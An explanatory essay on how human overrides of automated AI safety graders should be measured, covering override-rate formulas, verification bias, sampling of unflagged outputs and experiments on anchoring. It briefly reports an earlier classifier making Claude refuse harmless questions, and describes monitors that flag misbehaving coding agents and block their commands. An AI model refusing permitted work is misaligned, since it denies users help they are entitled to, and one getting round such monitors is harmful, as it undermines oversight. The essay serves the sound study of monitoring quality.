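# What human overrides reveal about automated safety graders

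## Automated safety graders and the people who correct them

An automated safety grader is a program that labels an AI system's output or action as safe or unsafe. Each label is called a verdict. Developers use graders because AI systems produce more text and take more actions than any staff could review. People still review some of them, and when a person replaces the grader's verdict with a different one, that decision is called an override. Organisations that log their reviews can collect overrides with little extra effort, but overrides are hard to interpret as evidence about the grader.

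Graders come in two main designs. A trained classifier learns to tell safe items from unsafe ones using thousands of examples that people have already labeled. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the examples. The other design is a language model that receives the item together with a rubric, the written criteria it is to apply. Developers can change the policy by editing the rubric, whereas a classifier would need retraining. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform rubric-based models, and they are faster and cheaper to run. The design matters for studying overrides because a disputed verdict from a rubric-based model can at least be checked against the written criterion it was supposed to apply.

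Rubrics vary widely in how much they spell out. The baseline prompt in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) asks a model to judge whether an output is harmful, without further criteria, and to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The alternative is a separate rubric for every test prompt. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) deals with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools. Its instructions ask the grader whether the agent stayed within what the user authorised, and whether its conduct was dangerous even so. They also tell the grader not to flag things such as safe refusals and harmless read-only operations "merely because harm is conceivable".

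### Where graders are used, and why people check them

One use of automated graders is scoring safety tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the model redo the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitoring model rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for the predecessor model.

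Graders also supply training signals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A consistent error in the grader can therefore end up in the model.

In live screening, a grader's verdict can stop something before it happens. OpenAI checks images and videos while its systems are still generating them, and in some recent launches safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two stages. According to its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that uses little computing power checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

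People still check automated graders because even recent ones make mistakes. *DailySafe* (2026) compared safety verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5 with manual judgments on 300 randomly chosen interactions, and they matched on 269 (89.7%). *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models on checking individual rubric items and found that "substantial noise remains". OpenAI's severity scale reserves level 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and every level 4 flag so far has been either a false positive or a hit in a synthetic test of the monitor. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that grading by models can add its own uncertainty when it isn't tied to human judgment or the facts of the task.

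People can't check everything, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human oversight and overrides essential in some safety-critical applications but often impractical, for example in a chat service with millions of users, because decisions come too fast. In practice, people review a sample or the cases the grader sends them.

### From rubric to override

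In a hypothetical example, a company that runs a health chatbot writes a rubric for answers about medicine doses. The rubric follows OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which recommends instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few short borderline examples. The instructions require the grader to return 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, with a brief reason. Under the criteria, an answer violates the policy if it gives a dose above the limit in the package leaflet, or any dose without asking what else the person has taken.

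A user with a cold writes that she took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at noon and asks when she can take more. The chatbot replies that she can take two more from four o'clock and should not exceed eight in 24 hours. The grader returns 1, giving as its reason that the answer gives a dose and does not ask about other medicines. The item goes into a queue, where a pharmacist sees that the answer matches the leaflet and changes the 1 to a 0. The log records the conversation's number, the versions of the grader and the rubric, both labels, the pharmacist's initials and the time.

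If the pharmacist is right, the grader raised a false alarm, which is a safe item labelled unsafe. A miss is the opposite error, an unsafe item labelled safe. If the chatbot had allowed sixteen tablets a day and the grader had returned 0, the answer would have stood, and in a company that queues only flagged items, no pharmacist would have opened it. OpenAI recommends in its guide that ambiguous cases go to manual review, but this helps only if the grader marks them as ambiguous. False alarms cause problems too. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions.

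A grader's error rates can mislead when they are calculated as shares of all answers. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 answers that a grader had also judged. The grader matched them on 234, missed 26 unsafe answers and, by subtraction, wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper gives error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, both as shares of all 270 answers, and describes the grader as "rarely too strict". It also states that 94.4% of the answers the grader labelled unsafe were unsafe, which implies about 195 unsafe answers in the sample and about 75 safe ones. On those numbers, the grader missed roughly 13% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged roughly 13% of the safe ones, so it was about equally prone to both errors.

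### Three acts called "override"

The pharmacist corrected a label in a review queue. People also use "override" to mean letting a blocked action proceed or reversing a decision on appeal. These three acts are different enough that their counts should not be pooled.

Annotators or specialist staff usually correct labels. For *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, two master's students in computer science independently checked each automated judgment. They had the task description, the rubric and the full log, and were told to "confirm or correct the binary verdict". Their override rate, the share of reviewed verdicts that they corrected, was below 5%. Reviewers like these have little at stake personally, because a correction changes a number in a table of results and no one is waiting for an action to go ahead.

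In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model evaluates certain commands that would run outside a restricted area of the computer. If it judges a command unsafe, the command does not run, and the agent receives a message telling it not to try anything substantially similar. Some products may let the user lift a block of this kind. She is under pressure to do so because she asked for the work and wants it finished, though she may also lose her files if the command is destructive. If she overrides the block, she may think the verdict was wrong, or she may agree that the command is risky and accept the risk.

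Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells users who believe the company wrongly suspended their account to appeal by logging in and filling out a form, after which its Safeguards team can investigate further. The user who appeals has a strong interest in a reversal, and staff of the company that imposed the ban make the decision. Someone who abused the service and escaped a ban has no reason to write in, so appeals against bans can expose false alarms but hardly ever missed violations. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Some of those bans may not rest on a grader's verdict, since the company also bans accounts created in unsupported locations, but if even 1% were mistaken, that would be 114,000 accounts.

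### What the reviewer sees first

The pharmacist knew the grader's verdict before reading the answer, and that knowledge can distort a review in two ways.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Drawing on research in aviation and task monitoring, Bengio and colleagues describe how people act on incorrect advice from an automated system and overlook problems that it fails to flag. A pharmacist shows this bias if she agrees with a wrong "unsafe" because the grader is usually right, or skims past the sixteen-tablet answer because it wasn't flagged.

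Anchoring is the tendency of a later judgement to shift towards a value seen first. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their demonstration, recounted in Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*, people who had watched a wheel of fortune stop at 65 gave a median guess of 45% for the share of African countries in the United Nations, while those who had seen it stop at 10 guessed 25%. The number influenced their guesses even though it was plainly irrelevant. Anchoring therefore differs from automation bias, which depends on trust in the machine, and this suggests that warning reviewers about a grader's mistakes may not be enough. A reviewer who distrusts a severity rating of 3 could still settle on 2 where she would have chosen 0 unaided.

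The obvious remedy is blind review, in which people label items without seeing the grader's verdict. The *Risky-Bench* students were confirming the grader's verdicts, so they must have seen them, and their low correction rate reflects their willingness to disagree as well as the grader's accuracy. The audit plan in *HAS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to blind review. Two reviewers independently label each sampled item using the grader's rubric, and a third settles their disagreements, a step called adjudication. If a second language model does the checking instead, it also needs to be blinded. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores compromise the independence of model judges.

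Blind review leaves two columns of labels, and the natural first step is to count how often they match. The count can flatter. If nearly every item is safe, two people who label at random, but mostly "safe", will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

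*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much percent agreement and kappa can differ. Two people, working blind, judged 60 test cases from a language-model application and agreed on 83.3% of them, but kappa was 0.359. The paper's other figures imply that one person passed 48 cases (80%) and the other 54 (90%). At those rates, they would both pass a case by chance 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and both fail it 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so p_e is 0.74. Their actual agreement was about 9 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 26. The more lenient of the two agreed with the automated system on 63.3% of cases, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa was exactly zero.

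Graders can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two language models grading the same delivery tasks in *Risky-Bench* reached 0.930, while the two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached 0.692 on different material. Models may agree because both are accurate or because they share a mistake.

The pharmacist's one-line log entry presents the same difficulty. The grader may have been wrong because it failed to take into account that the chatbot had asked about other medicines two messages earlier. The pharmacist may have been wrong because they read only the last exchange and missed that the user had mentioned a cold-and-flu powder at the start of the conversation. Many such powders contain paracetamol. Or the grader may have applied the rubric correctly and the pharmacist may have judged the answer correctly, in which case the fault lay in a rule that flags a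 chatbot for repeating the leaflet. The log would look the same in all three cases, so the override alone cannot show whether the grader, the reviewer or the rule was wrong.

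## What an override rate can and cannot measure

Even a thousand overrides don't by themselves show whether the grader, the reviewer or the rule was at fault. Some overrides correct wrong verdicts and others reverse right ones, and the number of each depends on both the reviewers and the grader.

### One rate, three unknowns

Suppose the pharmacist at the health chatbot company reviews 1,000 verdicts. The grader's error rate, e, is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of the wrong verdicts that she overrides. She will probably also reverse a few verdicts that were right, and the share of right verdicts that she reverses is the wrongful override rate, f. Her corrections make up a share e·d of all the verdicts and her mistaken reversals a share (1 − e)·f, so the override rate r is

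r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

If e is 10%, d is 90% and f is 2%, then 100 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the pharmacist overrides 90 of them. She also overrides 18 of the 900 right ones. That makes 108 overrides, a rate of 10.8%.

Now users start asking about children's doses, which depend on body weight, and the grader's error rate doubles to 20%. The pharmacist also finds these answers hard to check, so her detection rate drops to 40%, while f stays at 2%. She overrides 80 of the 200 wrong verdicts and 16 of the 800 right ones, 96 in total. The override rate therefore falls to 9.6%, even though the grader is wrong twice as often.

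The final labels are far worse in the second case. In the first case, 28 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, because the pharmacist missed 10 errors and introduced 18. In the second, 136 are wrong. Checking her overrides afterwards wouldn't reveal the change either, because 83% of them were justified in both cases (90 of 108 in the first and 80 of 96 in the second).

Solving the formula for the error rate gives e = (r − f) / (d − f), so calculating it requires d and f as well as r. With an override rate of 10% and an f of 2%, the error rate is 9% if reviewers catch 90% of the errors, and 29% if they catch 30%. A perfect grader would also have a 10% override rate if reviewers wrongly reversed a tenth of its verdicts. If d and f are equal, reviewers override right and wrong verdicts equally often, so r stays the same whatever the grader's error rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*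 (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats human oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection research has long measured d and f separately, because an observer can catch every real signal by reporting one every time.

An override rate becomes more useful once someone has measured e independently. Corrections can't outnumber overrides, so d is at most r/e. In the second case that limit is 9.6/20, or 48%, so the pharmacist lets through more than half of the wrong verdicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for dividing software security work between people and AI models, lists the override rate, compared with the machine's measured error rate, as one indicator of vigilant review. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate "is not reviewing". That seems right in the long run, but a short run without overrides proves little. If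 1% of verdicts are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, she has a 45% chance of making no justified overrides in 100 verdicts. If 5% are wrong, the chance is under 2%.

All of this assumes that each item has a correct label, and the choice of standard can change which term of the formula an override counts towards. The pharmacist's override of an answer that only repeats the leaflet is wrongful under the rubric and counts towards f, but if the standard is whether the answer could hurt anyone, the grader was wrong and the override counts towards d. The company has to pick one standard before it estimates anything.

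### When reviewers see only the flagged items

The formula describes only the verdicts that reviewers see. At the health chatbot company, reviewers see only flagged answers, which causes a separate problem even if they make no mistakes.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 outputs (3%) are unsafe. If the grader catches 80% of these and falsely flags 2% of the 9,700 safe ones, the review queue holds 240 unsafe outputs and 194 safe ones. Reviewers who make no mistakes clear the 194, so the override rate is 45% of the 434 flags. The other 60 unsafe outputs are among the 9,566 that the grader passed, which nobody reviews. The table compares this with three other situations, also assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

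| Situation | Flags | Flags that reviewers clear | Clearing rate | Misses that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 434 | 194 | 45% | 60 |
| Grader catches only 50% | 344 | 194 | 56% | 150 |
| Only 1% of outputs are unsafe | 278 | 198 | 71% | 20 |
| Higher threshold: grader catches 40%, falsely flags 0.5% | 169 | 49 | 29% | 180 |

The clearing rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of flags, so it rises when fewer unsafe outputs reach the queue. It rises when the grader gets worse at catching them, and it rises more in the third row, where the grader hasn't changed but users have sent fewer dangerous requests. The last row is probably the most worrying in practice. A team under pressure to reduce overrides can raise the threshold at which the grader flags an output. The clearing rate then falls from 45% to 29%, which looks like progress, but the number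 of misses triples.

The clearing rate measures what share of flags are false alarms, which matters for the reviewers' workload, but it gives no information about misses. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a team that reviews only flagged items leaves "silent false negatives" out of its monitoring data, and recommends including ordinary unflagged work in the human-reviewed sample.

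### Verification bias

Medical researchers had already encountered this problem with screening tests. Every patient screened gets a result, but usually only those with an abnormal result go on to have a biopsy or other test that shows whether they are ill. Calculating the screening test's accuracy from those patients alone produces an error known as verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

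*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

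Begg and Greenes's method applies the rate of disease among examined patients to everyone with the same test result. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans were ill, so the method estimates that about 67 of all 100 such patients were ill. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans was ill, which gives 50 of the 400. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cases, or 57%, although the uncorrected figures had made it seem very good at finding disease. The share of healthy patients it correctly passed rises from 58% to 91%.

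Researchers often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews. One found verification bias that the researchers hadn't recognised in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and the other found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

At the health chatbot company, a flag corresponds to an abnormal scan and the pharmacist's review to a biopsy. The company is worse off than the hospital because it reviews no unflagged answers. It only knows about unsafe answers that the grader flagged, so in its records the grader appears to catch 100% of them. Begg and Greenes's method can't correct this, because it needs the proportion of reviewed unflagged answers that were unsafe, and the company has reviewed none.

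### Reviewing a random share of unflagged items

The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the unflagged outputs too, and to weight each reviewed output by one divided by its chance of selection. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. Reviewers see every flagged output, so each of those counts once. If they also see a random 500 of the 9,566 unflagged outputs, each of those 500 had a 5.2% chance of selection and counts 19.1 times. The medical correction works the same way. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy, so each of those 40 counted ten times.

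*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm. A simple text search flags a fraction of a percent of the reports. The study answers eight questions about every flagged report, with a human audit of the answers, and one question about a random one-in-ten sample of the rest. It then adds the two parts to get a statewide count. The study sampled the unflagged reports because covering all of them would have been ten times the work, and a sample was judged likely to answer the question just as well.

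A safety grader's misses are hard to estimate because they are rare. The 500 unflagged outputs would contain about 3 of the 60 misses. If reviewers find exactly 3, multiplying by 19.1 gives an estimate of 57 misses, which is close to the true number, but chance could easily have produced a different count. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval fails with so few cases and gives a lower limit below zero. An exact binomial interval for 3 in 500 runs from 0.12% to 1.74%, which corresponds to between 12 and 167 misses and a catch rate between 59% and 95%. Even finding no misses would be compatible with up to about 57 of them.

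Cronin and Vickers show that a single patient can substantially change the corrected catch rate. In their example, the rate rises from 77% to 87% when one ill patient has a normal scan instead of two. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100%. No one in that study had a normal test and a bad examination result, and they calculate that one such patient would have lowered the rate to 70%.

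More reviewing helps only slowly, since reviewers would have to read half of the unflagged outputs to expect to find 30 of the 60 misses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about programs that scan AI agents' records for rule violations. The precision of a measured catch rate depends on how many real violations the sample contains. With 100 violations, a catch rate of about 85% has a margin of error of roughly 8.5 percentage points, and finding that many may be the main obstacle. At the 3% unsafe rate in our example, a random sample would need over 3,300 outputs to contain about 100 unsafe ones.

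### Sampling by the grader's score

Many graders score an output before labeling it, and misses tend to have scores just below the threshold. Reviewers can therefore sample high-scoring outputs more heavily and give them correspondingly lower weights.

Suppose 50 of the 60 misses are among the 1,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores. If reviewers check 250 outputs from that group and 250 from the remaining 8,566, they can expect to find about 13 misses instead of 3, nearly all of them in the first group. Each miss found in that group represents four in the estimate. The standard deviation of the estimated number of misses falls from 33 to 22, with the same number of outputs reviewed.

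Reviewers can sample too heavily from the high-scoring group. If they take 450 outputs from it and just 50 from the rest, each of those 50 counts 171 times in the estimate. Usually they find no miss among the 50 and the estimate comes out too low, but occasionally they find one and it jumps by 171. The standard deviation rises to 42, higher than with plain random sampling.

Pinterest has used score-based sampling daily for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across three policy areas, this method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 over sampling by number of views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval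 by about 46%, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. The system uses the score only to choose items, not to label them, and gives every item some chance of selection. If the lowest-scoring items had no chance of selection, violations the grader missed among them would never enter the sample, and no weighting could correct for their absence.

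Outputs can be divided by score band, but Jarmak suggests also sampling separately by task type or outcome, for instance 40 routine passes, 40 borderline cases and 40 defects from a stream in which only 2% are defects. Reviewers can calculate error rates within each group directly from such a sample, but to estimate the overall rate they must weight each group by its real frequency in the stream.

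### Selective labels

Unflagged outputs also reach reviewers by routes other than random sampling. The pharmacist may open a conversation because a user complained or an employee noticed something odd. These cases can't replace a random sample, because people looked at them for a reason, usually one related to whether the output was unsafe. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem in medicine. The share of positive results that are correct remains unbiased if only the test result decides who gets the definitive examination, but even that figure can be wrong if doctors also consider other information about the patient.

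Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The paper's main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. The paper's method for comparing algorithms with judges relies on differences between the judges. Similarly, when a grader blocks a coding agent's command, the command never runs, so no one observes whether it would have done any damage.

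The problem gets harder when the person deciding has information that isn't in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers this situation and, without further assumptions, can give only a range for the quantities it studies. A single value requires that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. Drawing a review sample at random meets both conditions by design, but a company that relies on complaints has to assume they hold.

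A recent study of heart patients shows how badly models can perform otherwise. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes three models trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination. The models predicted who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Among these patients, they scored 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For untested patients, the study had to use a different outcome, major cardiac events within 30 days, and the models scored 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance.

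Schubert and colleagues trace this to the doctors' reasons for testing. Doctors tested a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else was alarming, such as symptoms or blood results. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG could therefore be associated with disease, and a model could learn to treat it as a bad sign. The change of outcome may account for part of the drop, but their simulation produces the same failure with the outcome unchanged. A safety grader could plausibly go wrong in the same way. If reviewers open harmless-looking answers only after a complaint, most of the harmless-looking answers in the log will be unsafe, and a classifier trained on that log might flag harmless-looking answers everywhere.

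### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older methods in survey sampling, uses a small number of human labels to correct an average over many machine labels:

estimate = average verdict over all outputs − average of (verdict − human label) over the sample

Here 1 stands for unsafe and 0 for safe. In the example, the grader flags 4.34% of the 10,000 outputs. Suppose people label a random 500 of all the outputs blind and find 15 unsafe, where the grader had flagged 22. The grader overshot by 7 in 500, or 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.94%. How much this improves on the 500 human labels alone depends on how often the grader and the humans disagree. Here the confidence interval is only about 3% narrower, because the grader makes 254 errors,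 nearly as many as the 300 unsafe outputs. If the grader catches only 50% of unsafe outputs, the interval is about 11% wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the verdicts an adjustable weight, which can drop to zero if they don't help. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the machine's labels are biased. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting more human labels where the machine's predictions are least certain. The human labels need to come from the same stream as the verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which corrects a model's reported scores for its error rates, shows that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the outputs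 people labeled differ from those the grader judged.

### Measuring e, d and f separately

Measuring the error rate e requires blind labels on a random sample of items. The sample has to come from the same queue that produced the override rate, because a grader's error rate among flagged items can be many times its overall rate (45% against 2.5% in the example). A company would need roughly 200 blind labels to notice that its grader's error rate had doubled from 10% to 20%. With that many labels, the 95% interval is about 6% to 15% around a measured 10%, and about 15% to 26% around a measured 20%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which would produce blind labels during ordinary work.

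To measure d, the detection rate, someone plants items with deliberately wrong verdicts in the queue and counts how many the reviewers override, as researchers have done with dangerous commands in coding agents. If the pharmacist overrides 20 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is 40%, with an interval from 26% to 55%. The planted errors should resemble the grader's real ones, including both misses and false alarms. A reviewer who catches an answer recommending sixteen paracetamol tablets a day may still overlook a wrong dose for a child who weighs 14 kilograms.

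To measure f, the wrongful override rate, adjudicators judge the overridden items again without knowing which label came from the grader and which from the reviewer. Suppose they examine the 96 overrides from the second case and find that 16 were wrongful. Since e is 20% according to the blind labels, the pharmacist reviewed 800 right verdicts. The rate f is the share of those that were overridden, which is 16 out of 800, or 2%. Dividing 16 by 96 gives the share of overrides that were wrongful, which is 17%.

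The same adjudication gives a second estimate of d, the detection rate. The other 80 overrides were justified, so reviewers caught 80 of the 200 wrong verdicts in the queue, or 40%. If the estimate from the planted errors had been 70% instead, the most likely explanation would be that those errors were easier to spot than the grader's real mistakes, and the company should use the 40% estimate.

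## Experiments in which reviewers see the machine's verdict first

The pharmacist's detection rate depends partly on what she sees before she judges. To measure this effect, researchers show a machine's label to some reviewers and hide it from others, or they plant wrong labels and count how many the reviewers leave unchanged. The experiments described here used material such as interview quotes, company reports, mammograms and pictures of aircraft, not safety verdicts. In most of them, seeing a label made reviewers more likely to agree with it, but it is less certain how strong this effect would be in a safety queue.

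### Annotators who adopt the model's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to tag quotes from group conversations. The main material was 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing the Covid-19 pandemic and vaccination, with 20 possible tags, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. One set of workers saw only the quotes, while others also saw tags suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The suggestions appeared as a list under the quote, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted.

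The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's tags when they worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's tags chosen by all five annotators was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the tags were already highlighted.

The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured quality. Schroeder and colleagues scored its tags using F1, which combines the share of a model's tags that are correct with the share of the correct tags it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority tags of people working unaided and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. Its tags were the same in both calculations. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For one tag, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

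Anyone studying the conversations would also have drawn different conclusions depending on which group's tags they used. The unaided majority found 4 quotes in which people based their vaccination decision on data, while the majority who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. The assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. The assisted annotators weren't obviously careless, since they did about as well as the others on simple comprehension questions. They also felt more confident in their answers.

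The experiment doesn't show whose tags were better. Whether a quote expresses "resilience" is a matter of interpretation, and unaided workers may have missed tags that the suggestions helped others notice. Either way, the 0.79 is poor evidence of GPT-4's quality, because GPT-4 helped produce the labels it was scored against. A company has the same problem if it shows experts a safety grader's verdicts, asks them to correct the mistakes and then reports how often the experts agree with the grader. If it then uses those corrections to revise the grader, it will be fitting the grader partly to the grader's own earlier output.

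### Why agreement between reviewers stops being evidence of quality

Companies often check review quality by giving two people the same items. If the two work independently and agree far more often than chance would produce, the most likely explanation is that both are responding to something in the items. If both have seen the grader's verdict, they may instead agree because both accepted it.

Suppose half of a set of answers are unsafe, and two reviewers who can't see a grader's verdicts each mislabel 10% of the answers, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of the answers, and kappa is 0.64. Now suppose both see the grader's verdicts, 20% of which are wrong, equally often in each direction. If each reviewer accepts nine verdicts in ten without checking and judges the rest as before, they agree on 95% of the answers and kappa rises to 0.90, but each mislabels 19% of the answers,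 up from 10%.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. A majority vote of three blind reviewers of this kind is wrong on about 3% of the answers, because they rarely make the same mistake, but a majority vote of three reviewers who have seen the verdicts is wrong on about 20%, the grader's own error rate. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch. They also warn that studies praising the correction of machine labels have often measured quality by agreement between annotators, and so may have overestimated that quality.

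### When correcting takes more work than accepting

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value described as correct "according to the AI", and judged whether the value was right. The researchers had written the values themselves and planted errors in some of them. Experts had already established the true values, so the researchers could measure both the detection rate and the wrongful override rate directly. They counted only the last seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a right one.

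Half of the participants could reject a value with one click, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more wrong values stand, but they also rejected fewer right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, with participants handling 68% of the values correctly when they had to type and 66% when they didn't. Accuracy also did not differ in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject values, right or wrong.

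In many review tools, a reviewer can accept a verdict with one click but must fill in a form to override it, giving a reason, a policy clause and a severity level. Beck and colleagues mention justifications and follow-up questions as typical burdens of this kind. Survey researchers have long known that respondents learn to give whichever answer spares them further questions.

The effect on an override log can be misleading. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong, and the pharmacist's 108 overrides left 28 wrong labels. Suppose the company introduces a form, and her detection rate drops from 90% to 70% and her wrongful override rate from 2% to 1%. She then makes 79 overrides and leaves 39 wrong labels. The override rate has fallen from 10.8% to 7.9%, and the share of overrides that were justified has risen from 83% to 89%. Both changes look like improvements, but the grader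 has not changed and more of the final labels are wrong.

About 1,200 of the participants had also answered a survey about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI let more wrong values stand and were less accurate overall. Sceptics corrected more values, including some that had been right. Suspicion was usually justified in this experiment, because 57% of the values that counted were wrong. In a queue where 5% of verdicts are wrong, a tendency to reject right verdicts would do much more damage, so the result doesn't show that a company should hire sceptics.

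How often participants caught an error depended most on the kind of error. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the given definitions to recognise. A safety reviewer would probably have similar trouble with an answer that looks harmless but breaks a detailed rule.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much seeing the values worsened reviewers' performance. Ten tables are also too few to reveal fatigue over a long session. Records from coding agents can provide better evidence of that.

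### Human judges and GPT-4o at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares search systems using labels from trained human judges. In 2024 the systems also wrote answers with citations, and judges decided whether the cited passage supported each sentence fully, partly or not at all. Safety reviewers do a similar task when they compare a text with written criteria and pick a label.

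*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges' labels with GPT-4o's. On 22 topics, the judges labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch and matched GPT-4o on 56% of them. On 14 other topics, they labelled 4,165 sentences with GPT-4o's label in view and matched it on 72%.

The topics differed, so some of the 16-point gap may have arisen because the 14 topics were easier. The mix of labels doesn't explain the gap, since kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises from about 0.33 to 0.57 when calculated from the paper's counts. The remaining disagreements also suggest that the visible label had an effect. GPT-4o found full support where the human found none in 5.9% of the labels made from scratch and 6.3% of those made with its label in view. All other disagreements together fell from about 38% to 22%. Judges apparently still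 reversed GPT-4o when it seemed plainly wrong, but more often let its label stand when the choice was between neighbouring levels.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person label 537 of the sentences from scratch. On the topics without visible labels, this person's labels matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the first human's 31%. On the topics with visible labels, the figures were 52% and 37%.

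The team drew these sentences at random, about 15 from each topic, but only from those on which GPT-4o and the first human had disagreed. The sample therefore can't show how accurate GPT-4o was overall, since both may also have been wrong on sentences where they agreed. It can show which of them was right more often, because sentences they labelled the same way don't affect the comparison. If the third judge's labels were correct, GPT-4o would have been roughly 9 percentage points more accurate than the first human on the topics labelled from scratch (a lead of 20 points on the 44% of sentences in dispute). That estimate depends heavily on the third judge, who was one person and agreed with neither of them on 18% of those sentences. Another person might have sided with the first human more often.

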